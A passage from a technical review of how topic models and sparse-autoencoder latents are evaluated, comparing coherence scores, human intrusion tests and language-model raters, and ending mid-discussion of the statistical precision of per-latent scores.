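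Between 31 and 48 per cent of the differences that were significant by NPMI had no meaningful counterpart in the human scores. For $C_V$ the range was 19 to 45 per cent. Both metrics also missed real differences. People's scores still differed in 47 to 78 per cent of cases where two sets had equivalent NPMI, and in 26 to 49 per cent of cases where they had equivalent $C_V$.

Two random sets from the same pool are equally good on average, so this procedure resembles a comparison between models of similar quality, where mistakes are most likely. The error rates would presumably be lower when comparing a good model with a poor one.

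### Obscure words, obituaries and property listings

One cause of the disagreement was vocabulary. More than 90 per cent of the raters knew the words in topics from LDA and ETM, but only about 70 per cent knew those in topics from D-VAE. Topics with higher NPMI or $C_V$ tended to have fewer familiar words, with a correlation of −0.29. People who knew the words in D-VAE's topic about fungi, which includes "basidia" and "hyphae", rated it 2.6 on average, while those who didn't rated it 2.1.

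When Hoyle and colleagues removed the answers of people who didn't know the words, D-VAE's human scores improved considerably. The correlations between human scores and NPMI, using Wikipedia counts, rose from 0.36–0.48 to 0.39–0.59. NPMI's rating of D-VAE was therefore partly right, at least for readers with the necessary knowledge. Specialists, such as mycologists, may want topics that crowdworkers reject. But even with these answers removed, at least one in six significant differences was still false.

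Vocabulary doesn't explain all the disagreements. The table gives some of the largest ones in the *New York Times* topics.

| First words of the topic | Model | NPMI | Average rating (1 to 3) | Intruder found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev | D-VAE | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| condolences, mourns, mourn, board_of_directors, heartfelt | D-VAE | 0.38 | 2.60 | 23% |
| bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year | LDA | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
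| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured | D-VAE | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
| city, mayor, state, new_york, new_york_city | LDA | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

The first topic consists of abbreviations from company earnings reports. Most raters found the intruder but still gave the topic a low rating, perhaps because an ordinary word stands out among abbreviations even to someone who doesn't understand them. The last two topics are easy to understand, but their words may rarely appear within ten words of each other, which would keep NPMI low.

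The second and third topics come from obituaries and property listings. Both make sense to a reader who knows these parts of the newspaper, since a board of directors may publish its condolences and a listing gives yearly taxes as well as the number of bedrooms. Without that context, "board_of_directors" and "taxes" look like intruders. Only 23 per cent of the raters found the real intruders, compared with 17 per cent expected from guessing. The obituary topic still had a good average rating, because one odd word matters less when people judge the whole list. For topics like these, an intrusion test measures whether the words are related in general use, and a low score doesn't mean that the topic misrepresents the collection.

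### Asking experts for labels

Newman and colleagues had told their raters that a useful topic is one a person can easily label, but the raters didn't have to write the label. Doogan and Buntine (2021), in *Topic Model or Topic Twaddle?*, argued that people are poor judges of whether they could do a task, so they had four experts label the topics. They used tweets about Australian politics, which were full of slang and local references. They fitted LDA and MetaLDA, a model for short texts that uses word vectors, with between 10 and 60 topics. For each topic, the experts read the ten top words and either wrote a label or reported that they couldn't.

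None of the coherence scores, which included NPMI, $C_V$ and UMass, correlated significantly with the number of experts who could label a topic or with how much they agreed on the label. The topic "red, wear, flag, blue, gold, black, tape, tie, green, iron" had the ninth-highest NPMI of the 60 topics in its model, but the experts couldn't label it. Its NPMI is probably high because many of its words are colours, which often occur together in ordinary text.

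Both human measures were coarse, since at most four experts could label a topic. The experts also agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.45 and 0.58 for the 60-topic models (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This noise could have hidden a weak relationship, but a strong one should still have been visible, because Doogan and Buntine had 130 topics for each combination of model and dataset.

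Two experts also read the thirty most representative tweets of each topic in the 60-topic models. This exposed an error that no test of word lists can detect, because a coherent list can still be misleading. Experts labelled one topic "Gun control" from the words "law, bill, power, gun, democracy, control", but the tweets were about a law against foreign interference.

Doogan and Buntine found the scores unreliable for choosing the number of topics as well. NPMI was highest with 60 topics when they counted co-occurrences in Wikipedia, but with 10 when they used Australian news articles. Which model scored higher could also depend on which topics they averaged over. MetaLDA had a higher NPMI than LDA when they averaged over the best half of each model's topics, but a lower one when they averaged over all topics.

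### Top2Vec and BERTopic on philosophy of science

In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau and colleagues gave the tests to philosophy students with training in philosophy of science. The collection was 16,917 articles from eight journals in that field. They compared six methods, each with about 10, 25 and 50 topics. Two of these, Top2Vec and BERTopic, represent documents as vectors, group similar documents into clusters, and choose words to describe each cluster. BERTopic chooses the words whose frequency is most characteristic of the cluster, and Top2Vec chooses the words whose vectors are closest to its centre.

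Top2Vec had the highest $C_V$ of the six methods, between 0.72 and 0.80, and the lowest intrusion accuracy, 0.69. BERTopic had the second-lowest $C_V$, between 0.52 and 0.62, and the highest intrusion accuracy, 0.90. Across the six methods, the rank correlation between $C_V$ and intrusion accuracy was about −0.6. With only six methods, a correlation this strong could easily arise by chance, so it doesn't show that a higher $C_V$ goes with worse topics. But it gives researchers little reason to choose between these methods by $C_V$.

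The scores for individual models are also very uncertain. Five students judged each topic, and BERTopic's average includes a perfect score on a model with only ten topics. Its accuracy with 54 topics was 0.82. But Top2Vec did poorly at every size, so its low score doesn't depend on a single model.

Prouteau and colleagues suspected that technical vocabulary and abstract concepts make co-occurrence a poor guide to coherence. But they had no general collection for comparison, so the cause could also be how these methods choose their words. They computed $C_V$ from the journals themselves, and counts from a larger, more general collection might have given a different ranking.

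### The difficulty of the intruder

An intrusion score depends on both the topic and the intruder. The usual rule for choosing intruders uses only the ranks of words within topics, so it can still pick a word closely related to the topic, as it did for the correlated topic model in 2009.

After the experiment, Prouteau and colleagues measured the effect by using a language model to turn the words into vectors and calculating the average cosine similarity between each intruder and the topic's four top words. Accuracy was lower when the similarity was higher, with a correlation of −0.145 over 330 questions. The correlation was statistically significant (p = 0.008) but small, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation in accuracy between questions.

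BERTopic and Top2Vec tended to have dissimilar, and therefore easier, intruders, while another clustering method, CFMF-emb, had harder ones. To adjust for this, Prouteau and colleagues fitted a line relating intruder similarity to accuracy and scored each question by its distance from that line. BERTopic lost 1.35 percentage points, but the ranking of the six methods stayed the same, with Top2Vec last despite its easier questions.

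A correction like this is only as reliable as the similarity measure it uses. Prouteau and colleagues recommended controlling similarity when choosing the intruders, so that the questions are equally hard across models. They had already controlled word frequency by choosing intruders about as common in the corpus as the topic's top words.

### Word mixing as a test of distinct topics

A model could do well on every coherence test by finding the same good topic fifty times. Researchers usually check for this with topic diversity, the share of distinct words among the top words of all topics. But diversity only detects repeated words. The topics "doctor, disease, hospital" and "physician, illness, clinic" share no words, so their diversity is perfect, although most readers would call them the same topic.

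Prouteau and colleagues designed topic word mixing to test for this with people. A rater sees eight words and decides whether they come from one topic or two. Half of the questions show the top eight words of one topic, and the rest show the top four words from each of two topics. To make the test harder, they paired each topic with the most similar one in the same model. Four of the eight words are in bold. In a mixed set these are one topic's words, and in a single-topic set they are a random half. Raters therefore only have to judge whether the two groups belong together, without sorting the words themselves.

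Top2Vec had the highest F1 score, 0.80, and CFMF-emb was second with 0.75. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected, and 1 is perfect.) Top2Vec also had nearly perfect diversity, between 0.98 and 1.00. But CFMF-emb did better than the related method CFMF on word mixing despite having lower diversity, so word mixing and diversity aren't interchangeable measures.

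The students agreed much less on this task than on intrusion. Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.27 for mixing and 0.69 for intrusion. The mixing score also depends partly on coherence. If the words of a single topic don't fit together, a rater will reasonably say that there are two topics, and the model loses points for a fault unrelated to overlap.

Two topics can also be similar without being redundant. In *Similar but Not Redundant*, Denley, Nicol and Chantler (2026) fitted models with about 320 topics to patents and court cases, then used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to compare 3,491 pairs of topics with similar vectors. GPT-4o classified 83 per cent of the pairs as distinct. "Contract Interpretation Principles" and "Statutory Interpretation Principles" had a similarity of 0.893 but concern different legal doctrines. "Tax Assessment Objections" and "Taxation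 Objection Appeals" had a lower similarity, 0.861, but GPT-4o classified them as redundant, so no similarity threshold can separate these two pairs correctly.

### Language models as raters

Language models offered a way to get closer to human judgment without recruiting people. In *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models*, Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the rating and intrusion tasks for the 300 topics from the 2021 study, with instructions similar to those for the crowdworkers. The table shows the rank correlations with the human scores. For NPMI and $C_V$, Stammbach and colleagues used the best result from any setting, a choice that favoured these older scores.

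| | Ratings, *New York Times* | Ratings, Wikipedia | Intrusion, *New York Times* | Intrusion, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPMI | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| $C_V$ | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| ChatGPT | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Agreement between groups of people | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

ChatGPT's ratings were clearly better than either formula and close to human agreement. It was no better than the formulas on intrusion. Its accuracy there was almost the same as people's, at 72.2 per cent compared with 71.2, but it found the intruder in different topics than people did. Matching human accuracy therefore isn't enough to validate an automatic rater, because two raters with the same average can disagree about which topics are coherent.

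Stammbach and colleagues also tested whether ChatGPT could help choose the number of topics. They fitted LDA models with 20 to 400 topics to collections that people had already sorted into categories, and measured how well each model's topics matched those categories. ChatGPT's ratings of the word lists did not track this match. A second method worked better, in which ChatGPT labelled a topic's ten most representative documents one at a time, and the topic scored well if most of them got the same label. For summaries of US bills, which had 21 categories, this method indicated 20 topics and the word ratings indicated 100. The researchers had developed the prompt on the bills, but the document labels also tracked the categories on Wikipedia articles.

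Researchers now also use language models to check the older formulas. Denley and colleagues computed NPMI, $C_V$ and UMass for 270 model configurations and compared them with GPT-4o's ratings and intrusion accuracy. UMass had correlations of 0.56 to 0.66 with intrusion accuracy on all three of their collections. NPMI and $C_V$ correlated positively with GPT-4o's results on patents for laser technology, but negatively or not significantly on court cases. These results seem to favour UMass, which had done worst in several comparisons with people, although some of its correlation may only reflect the number of topics, which ranged from 20 to 320. Both UMass and intrusion accuracy fell as that number grew. People did not judge these topics, and a language model's intrusion results had been a weak guide to people's in 2023.

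Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Reading Tea Leaves*, used a language model to describe documents instead of rating topics. Their method, WALM, compares a topic model's most probable words for a document with keywords that a language model generates for the same document. In the simplest version, the score is the number of shared words divided by the total length of both lists. If each list has five words and three are the same, the score is 3/10 = 0.3, and a perfect match gives 0.5. Other versions also count synonyms or compare word vectors.

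WALM tests topics and topic proportions together, which is useful because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Yang and colleagues showed that NPMI and accuracy in classifying documents often favoured different stages of the same training run. But WALM can miss bad topics because it depends only on the probabilities of words in documents. It would give the blended cooking and football topics from the earlier example the same score as the clean ones. Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025) also reported in *ProxAnn* that the language model's keywords matched human keywords well on only one of two collections.

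### Evaluation by use

ProxAnn is a test based on how social scientists use topic models. They typically read some documents from a topic, decide what it is about, and then apply that category to other documents. The test has three steps:

1. A rater reads fifteen top words and seven documents from a topic and writes a label for it.
2. The rater scores seven further documents from 1 to 5 for how well they fit the label. The documents range from those with a high share of the topic to one with almost none.
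3. The rater ranks the same seven documents by how well they represent the label.

A topic scores well if the rater ranks those documents in the same order as the topic's share in each. Kendall's tau measures the agreement. It is a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. A topic about obituaries could do well on this test because the rater sees the documents before judging.

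In this study, Hoyle and colleagues compared LDA with BERTopic and the contextualised topic model, a neural model that uses document vectors. They used Wikipedia articles and summaries of US bills, and at least three crowdworkers judged each of 48 topics. LDA did best and BERTopic worst. BERTopic had done best in the philosophy intrusion test. The collections differ, but the contrast is a reason not to judge a model only by its word lists. BERTopic may have done worst partly because it assigns each document to a single cluster, which can leave a relevant document outside the topic.

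Hoyle and colleagues included six clusters made from Wikipedia's own categories to check that the task was clear. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was at least 0.80 for these clusters. For the models' topics it was between 0.44 and 0.74 on Wikipedia and between 0.31 and 0.49 on the bills, so the lower agreement probably reflects less coherent topics or less familiar material.

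They also had language models carry out the same steps. The next table shows how closely the topic rankings from different scores matched the average human ranking, again using Kendall's tau. The last row shows how closely one person's results matched those of the others.

| | Wikipedia, scoring documents | Bills, scoring documents | Wikipedia, ranking documents | Bills, ranking documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
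| NPMI | −0.15 | 0.01 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| One person | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

The language models predicted the human ranking about as well as one person did, and NPMI did not predict it at all. The Wikipedia results are stronger evidence against NPMI than the results on the bills, where people hardly agreed about which topics were better, so no score could have done well. With only 24 topics per collection, all the figures are imprecise. NPMI also measures only a topic's top words. The results show that the coherence of those words is a poor guide to whether the topic sorts documents in a way people recognise, but NPMI may still measure that coherence correctly.

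When judging single documents, the larger language models were at least as close to the other raters as a randomly chosen person was. But Hoyle and colleagues pointed out that ProxAnn replaces only one rater. Disagreement between several people is a strong sign of a bad topic, and a single automatic rater can't show it.

### Where automatic scores remain useful

The main argument for the older formulas is cost. Hoyle and colleagues spent $2,085 on the 2021 surveys to evaluate six fitted models. They couldn't have paid people to judge all 164 settings of each kind of model, so they used NPMI to choose which ones to test. A formula also gives the same result every time from the same word counts and settings, while a commercial language model may change or disappear. Despite their negative results, Doogan and Buntine expected coherence scores to keep "a critical role" and thought that counts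 from relevant text, such as Australian news, could make the scores more informative.

The evidence supports this defence when researchers use scores for a first selection among versions of the same kind of model, with the same collection, reference corpus and settings. Many of the factors that make scores hard to compare, such as vocabulary, then stay roughly constant. The defence is weaker for comparisons between different kinds of model, such as LDA, D-VAE, BERTopic and Top2Vec, which differ in how common their top words are or how they choose them. In either case, small differences in score need human judgments.

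Automatic scores can also help find bad topics, as the UMass score did for the medical research abstracts in 2011. But some low-scoring topics are good. In the 2021 data, the D-VAE topic "continental_army, expedition, militia, frigate, musket" had an NPMI of just 0.11 but an average rating of 3.00, the highest possible.

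## From word vectors to transformer activations, 2019 to 2024

While topic modellers were finding the limits of coherence scores, other researchers began learning sparse dictionaries from transformer activations instead of word vectors. The mathematics hardly changed, but a short list of top words, which had been enough for an intrusion test on a topic or a word vector, no longer adequately described a dictionary entry.

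### Word factors and transformer factors

In *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote 300-dimensional GloVe vectors as sparse, non-negative combinations of 1,000 "word factors". They named the factors by reading each one's strongest words, often around a hundred. One list included "hospital", "medical" and "physician", and another "strongest", "funniest" and "largest". They failed to identify just under 10 per cent of the factors. They ran no test with outside raters.

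The factors separated the senses of ambiguous words. "Apple" was a mixture of factors for technology, fruit, dessert and organisms. "King" included a bedding factor in vectors trained on a web crawl, probably because of king-size beds, but not in vectors trained on Wikipedia. Each word has the same vector in every context, though, so "apple" keeps its fruit component in a sentence about phones. Zhang and colleagues recognised this limit and suggested applying the method to transformers.

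In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), Yun, Chen and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, learned one dictionary for all twelve layers of BERT, a transformer Google released in 2018. Each item was now a word in a particular sentence, and they printed the strongest examples of each "transformer factor" with the surrounding text.

One factor was active on the word "left". In the input layer its strongest examples mixed "left his family", "left wing" and "left hand", but by layer 4 "left" was a verb in all of them. A simple classifier using only this factor's activation could tell whether "left" was a verb about as well as a version of BERT trained for the task (F1 scores of 96.5 and 96.3 per cent). Yun and colleagues labelled the factor "leaving, exiting", but their examples also include a man who "left everything to his son" and a story "left unfinished",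 so the evidence supports labelling it as "left" used as a verb better than it supports that meaning.

Other factors had no characteristic word. One was active where a passage repeated itself, whatever the repeated words were. Another seemed to detect a series of adjectives. Yun and colleagues tested this by rewriting one of its strongest examples, a review of an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun" songs. The activation was 9.5 for the original, 9.2 with other words of praise and 8.2 with negative adjectives. It fell to 6.2 with neutral adjectives such as "electronic", but was 7.8 when they deleted three of the adjectives and kept the praise. The factor therefore probably depends on the language of reviews as well as on the series of adjectives. This would have been hard to learn from the top examples alone.

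### Sparse autoencoders on language models

Yun and colleagues solved an optimisation problem for each batch of vectors, in up to 1,000 steps. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces those steps with one pass through its encoder, as SPINE had done for word vectors. Yun's dictionary took about two days to learn from about 40 million vectors on one graphics processor. In 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained SAEs on up to 50 million vectors in under an hour, on a more recent processor. Their paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, describes the approach as similar to Yun's, but a report by Sharkey and colleagues on recovering features from superposition directly inspired it.

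Bricken and colleagues also chose SAEs because they can be trained on far more data, in this case 8 billion activation vectors. They also worried that the older algorithms might be "too strong" and recover features that the network itself cannot read from its activations. An SAE's encoder resembles a layer of the network, so its ability to read features should be similar to the network's.

Bricken and colleagues evaluated their latents in three ways, none of which was an intrusion test. Their team included Adly Templeton, who had run an intrusion test on word vectors. Templeton then led Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which applied SAEs to a production-scale language model. O'Neill, Ye and colleagues (2024) report in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* that *Scaling Monosemanticity* found that larger SAEs split the latents of smaller ones into narrower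 latents and also had latents for concepts missing from the smaller SAEs.

### What a word list hides

Each word appears only once when a vocabulary is ranked by a dimension of a word vector, but a latent's ranking is of tokens in context, so the same word can fill all the top places. Cunningham and colleagues found one latent for apostrophes that typically come before "s", another for those in "I'll" and "we'll", and a third for those in "don't" and "won't". The top five tokens for each would all be apostrophes. In one of the larger dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues, more than a hundred latents were active mainly on "the", each in different contexts.

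A list of different words can be misleading too. Suppose a latent's top tokens are "but", "unfortunately", "although" and "however". Raters would easily spot "kettle" as an intruder, and most would label the latent "words of contrast". The table shows passages for this invented latent, with active tokens in bold.

| Passage | Highest activation |
|---|---|
| Thank you for applying, **but we have** chosen another candidate. | 9.2 |
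| The panel admired your plan. **Unfortunately, we** cannot fund it this year. | 8.7 |
| Your poems are charming, **although they** do not suit our magazine. | 7.9 |
| It was kind of you to invite me, **however** I am busy on Friday. | 3.1 |
| The room was small but comfortable. | 0 |

The latent activates in polite rejections and often stays active for a few tokens after the contrast word. It does not activate on an ordinary "but". The word list would pass an intrusion test but still give the wrong meaning for the latent.

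How well a label fits a latent can also depend on how strongly the latent is active. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script, which made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent was active. The share was 98 per cent at the highest activations and 25 per cent at the lowest, so a reader of the top examples would see almost nothing but Arabic. The weak activations may matter less, since in this one-layer network a latent's effect on the output grows with its activation.

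Even full passages are sometimes not enough for a rater to tell what a latent represents. Base64 is a code that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, and a dictionary of 4,096 had three. One of the three activated more on letters and another on digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until Bricken and colleagues decoded its strings and found readable text. A rater who saw only the encoded strings would have little chance of telling them from other base64.

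The number of latents also made human testing harder. At the rate that Murphy and colleagues paid in 2012, one cent for each of three answers, one question about each of a million latents would cost $30,000. Researchers can test a random sample, as they did with word vectors, and get a good estimate of the average. But they still would not know whether to trust their reading of any latent outside the sample, including one that turns out to matter for some behaviour of the network.

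### The interpretability illusion in BERT

A more serious weakness of top passages is that the pattern they show can depend on the dataset, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They took one vector per sentence from BERT's last layer and looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs, the top Wikipedia sentences began with a date and described an event, and the top sentences from a collection of novels had characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each set looked coherent, so anyone who had seen only one would have had a plausible but probably wrong idea of the neuron.

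Bolukbasi and colleagues tested how common this was using sets of ten sentences from four collections. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in BERT's vector space, or random sentences. Two annotators, who did not know whether a set was random, looked for a property that at least three of its sentences shared.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets judged | Both annotators found a pattern |
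|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Random directions did as well as neurons. When a pattern was present, an average of about seven of the ten sentences fitted it. Neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. The sample is small, but the gap between the top sentences and random ones is much too large to be due to chance.

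Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed three causes. The four collections occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction come from a different region in each collection. The top ten sentences also often come from one neighbourhood, where sentences tend to be alike, so they resemble each other even if the direction has no general meaning. Finally, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another recorded 23 in 40.

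Some directions did have a consistent meaning, but the top sentences were a poor way to find it. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how the frequency of common words changed as a neuron's activation increased. In any one collection, the frequency rose or fell steadily for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron–word pairs. It rose steadily in all four collections, or fell steadily in all four, for about 1.6 per cent of pairs, far more than chance would produce.

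Any test built on top items has this problem. If seven of a direction's top ten sentences share a pattern, about two-thirds of random draws of four from those ten will include at least three that share it, and raters could often find an intruder. A random direction might therefore score well, so experimenters need to test random directions in the same way to show that training a dictionary has achieved something. They also need passages from more than one kind of text to show that a latent has a stable meaning.

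This matters less for topic models, since a topic is meant to describe one collection. It is less clear how much it affects SAE latents. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied neurons and random directions in whole-sentence vectors. These have some value for every sentence, whereas a latent is computed for each token and is exactly zero on most of them. But the Arabic latent shows that a latent's strongest examples can also be unrepresentative, and Bricken and colleagues warned that many neurons with several meanings appear to have only one if people look only at the strongest examples.

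For their human evaluation, they therefore divided each latent's range of activation into eleven equal intervals and took examples from all of them. One researcher scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were latents and which were neurons. The rubric covered how clear the explanation was and how well it fitted both the examples and the latent's effect on the next token. A score above 8 meant the latent was quite interpretable. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, for which the researcher usually couldn't form any hypothesis. With only one rater, the study couldn't measure whether raters would agree, but it tested much more of each latent than a list of top words would have.

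### Written explanations scored by prediction

The method that largely took the place of intrusion tests came from Bills and colleagues at OpenAI in 2023. One language model writes an explanation of a neuron, and another uses the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on new text. The better the predictions, the higher the score. Cunningham and colleagues adapted it to latents as follows:

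1. Run 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, through the network and record the latent's activation on every token.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the twenty fragments with the highest activation and ask it to explain when the latent is active.
3. Give the explanation to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the activation of every token in ten other fragments, five with high activation and five random.
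4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The method needs no human participants, so it can cover thousands of latents, and it also labels each one. In the early layers of a small language model, SAE latents scored far higher than neurons, random directions and the results of two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last.

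The score depends on the explanation as well as on the latent. Cunningham and colleagues reported scores for the first five latents in one dictionary. The explanation "Legal terms and court case references" scored only 0.19, perhaps because the latent had no clear meaning or because the description was too vague to predict particular tokens. The highest score, 0.57, went to an explanation that combined the number 5 with weaker activation on personal names and some nouns. A latent with several apparently unrelated meanings can therefore score high if the explanation lists them.

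The choice of text also affects the scores. Most latents are inactive on most random fragments, so a mixture of top and random fragments mainly tests whether the explanation can distinguish strong activation from none. When Cunningham and colleagues used only random fragments, all the scores fell considerably, although SAE latents still scored higher than the alternatives. They noted that small random samples contain few strong activations and so probably underestimate the true correlation. Bricken and colleagues, who used Claude to write and test the explanations, took half of their examples from across the range of activation. Latents again scored higher than neurons.

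Predicting every activation was expensive. Bricken and colleagues estimated that simulating 100,000 latents on one text of 4,096 tokens would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 at 2023 prices. O'Neill and colleagues used a simpler version for SAEs trained on vectors of scientific abstracts. A language model read the explanation and stated how confident it was that the latent would be active on an abstract, without predicting how strongly. They tested each latent on only six abstracts, three active and three inactive, so the scores are more useful averaged across latents than individually.

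### Forced choice between images

Researchers studying vision networks developed a test that needs no written explanation. Paulo and Belrose trace it to Borowski and colleagues (2020) and Zimmermann and colleagues (2023). A participant sees two images and uses reference examples to choose the one that strongly activates a particular unit of the network. Random guessing is right half the time.

In both tests, the experimenter knows the correct answer from the network's activations, and a person can recognise a pattern without being able to name it, such as a texture that has no common word. The forced-choice test also shares the weakness of relying on top items, because a person can tell a strongly activating image from an inactive one without understanding what happens at intermediate activations. Paulo and Belrose drew on both traditions when they revived intrusion tests for SAE latents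 in 2025.

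## Intruder tests on dictionary latents

Explanation scores depend on both the latent and how well a language model describes it. Paulo and Belrose wanted a score that depended on the latent alone, so they gave the evaluator passages instead of a description.

### Scoring a latent without describing it

Their first objection to descriptions was practical. A researcher has to decide which passages the describing model sees and how many, how to mark the active tokens, and how long the description should be, and any of these choices may change the score. Later evidence supports this objection. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied the procedure behind four such scores and concluded that researchers can't assume the scores reflect stable properties of the latents. One average score ranged from −0.13 to 0.46 over five draws, but stayed between 0.48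 and 0.50 when they only reworded the prompt.

Paulo and Belrose also questioned whether a latent's meaning must fit into a few words for the latent to be interpretable. They call a latent interpretable if a person can tell the passages that activate it from those that don't, even if the person can't put the difference into words. This definition works for comparing dictionaries, but a researcher who wants to tell others what a latent responds to still needs a description.

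The test had a theoretical motivation too. Paulo and Belrose credit a discussion with the neuroscientist David Klindt for starting their work, and they cite Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, as an inspiration. Klindt and colleagues get around the lack of a list of true features by assuming that these features are easier to understand than mixtures of them. A neuron that responds only to elephants, for example, is easier to understand than one that responds to elephants and balls. If $I$ measures interpretability from 0 to 1, and $f_i$ and $f_j$ are two true features, each with a score of 1, the assumption is

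$$I(a f_i + b f_j) < 1 \quad\text{for non-zero } a \text{ and } b$$

The average of $I$ over a whole dictionary then indicates how well training has separated the features, regardless of the latents' order. Klindt and colleagues suggested intrusion tests as one way to measure $I$ but ran none. Their argument also depends entirely on the assumption. One-hot word vectors would get a perfect score from anyone who knew what each dimension stood for, yet they recover nothing about how words are related.

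### Five passages in place of six words

To make one item for a latent, Paulo and Belrose

1. chose one of its ten activation deciles at random and drew four passages from that decile,
2. drew an intruder from passages that activate other latents but not this one,
3. highlighted the active tokens in the four passages and the same average number of randomly chosen tokens in the intruder, and
4. presented the five passages as a numbered list and asked for the number of the intruder.

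Each passage is 32 tokens long. In the paper's example, a latent for units of measurement is active in "2000 kg of steel" and "10 tons of wheat", and the intruder is about a dog on a walk. The latent's score is the share of items on which the evaluator identifies the intruder, averaged over the deciles.

| | Topics, 2009 | Latents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Items shown | five words and an intruder | four passages and an intruder |
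| Genuine items | the most probable words in the topic | random passages from one activation decile |
| Intruder | improbable in this topic, probable in another | does not activate this latent, activates another |
| Extra information | none | highlighted tokens |
| Chance of guessing right | 17% | 20% |
| Raters | eight paid workers per topic | the two authors, and language models |
| What varies between answers | mainly the rater | mainly the passages |

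The last row changes what the score means. In 2009, eight people looked at nearly the same six words, so model precision measured how much people agreed about one list. A latent's human score comes from one person, or at most two, who looked at many different samples of its activations. It measures how consistently someone can recognise the latent, but is weak evidence of whether other people would.

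The new test also covers much more of the component. Topic raters saw only a topic's most probable words, whereas a latent's score weights its weakest activations as heavily as its strongest. Paulo and Belrose also drew the four passages in each item from one decile, which avoided mixing strong and weak examples.

The rule for intruders is similar to but looser than the 2009 rule of Chang and colleagues, which required the intruder to be prominent in another topic. In a TopK autoencoder with $k = 32$, about 32 latents are active on every token, so practically any passage activates some other latent, and the intruder is close to a random piece of text.

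### Accuracy of people and language models

The human part of the study covered 56 latents from the four SAEs on SmolLM2, about 14 per layer. Accuracy averaged 65 per cent overall and 78 per cent for passages from the highest deciles. It was above 80 per cent for a third of the latents and below 30 per cent for one in seven. In the conference version, Paulo and Belrose nearly doubled the sample, and the main figures hardly changed.

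| | 56 latents (2025) | 105 latents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy | 65% | 64% |
| Human accuracy, highest deciles | 78% | 78% |
| Rank correlation of human scores with Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Correlation of human scores with fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Correlation of human scores with detection | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The larger sample probably includes the smaller one, so the second column isn't an independent replication.

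Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed with the human scores far better than ChatGPT had on topics in 2023, when the correlation for intrusion was below 0.4. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Hoyle and colleagues had selected the models behind the 2021 topics for high NPMI, while the latents ranged from obvious to impossible to interpret, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to reach. A passage with highlighted tokens also gives a language model more information than a single word does. The choice of evaluator still matters. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model tested, found only 27 per cent of the intruders, and its correlation with the human scores was 0.64 on the first 56 latents and 0.52 on the larger set.

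People mostly scored higher than Claude. Paulo and Belrose saw this as an encouraging sign that language models weren't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see. But memory may explain part of the gap. Claude saw each item afresh, while a person who has seen ten items from one latent may remember what it responds to. Paulo and Belrose mixed items from different latents together, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

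Unlike intruder tests, fuzzing and detection use a written explanation of the latent. In detection, a language model reads the explanation and decides whether a passage contains any token that activates the latent. In fuzzing, it decides whether the highlighted tokens are ones that activate it. Intruder scores follow fuzzing more closely, presumably because both tasks direct attention to particular tokens. A correlation of 0.69 leaves about half of the variation unexplained, and a latent with a high intruder score and a low fuzzing score may have a meaning that is hard to express, or its explanation may be poor.

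Paulo and Belrose concluded that people don't need an explicit explanation to decide whether a latent should be active. Their raters weren't given one, but they may well have formed one in their heads ("these are all units of measurement"). Latents that people recognise reliably but nobody can describe would be much better evidence for the wider claim about meaning and words, but the paper gives no examples.

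### How much ten prompts can tell

The human scores for individual latents are imprecise, because each latent got only 10 to 20 prompts on average. If the true accuracy is $p$ and there are $n$ independent prompts, the standard error of the score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For $p = 0.65$ and $n = 10$, this is 0.15. A latent that scored 65 per cent could easily have a true accuracy of 50 or 80 per cent. The next table also shows the lowest score that is significantly better than guessing in a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level.

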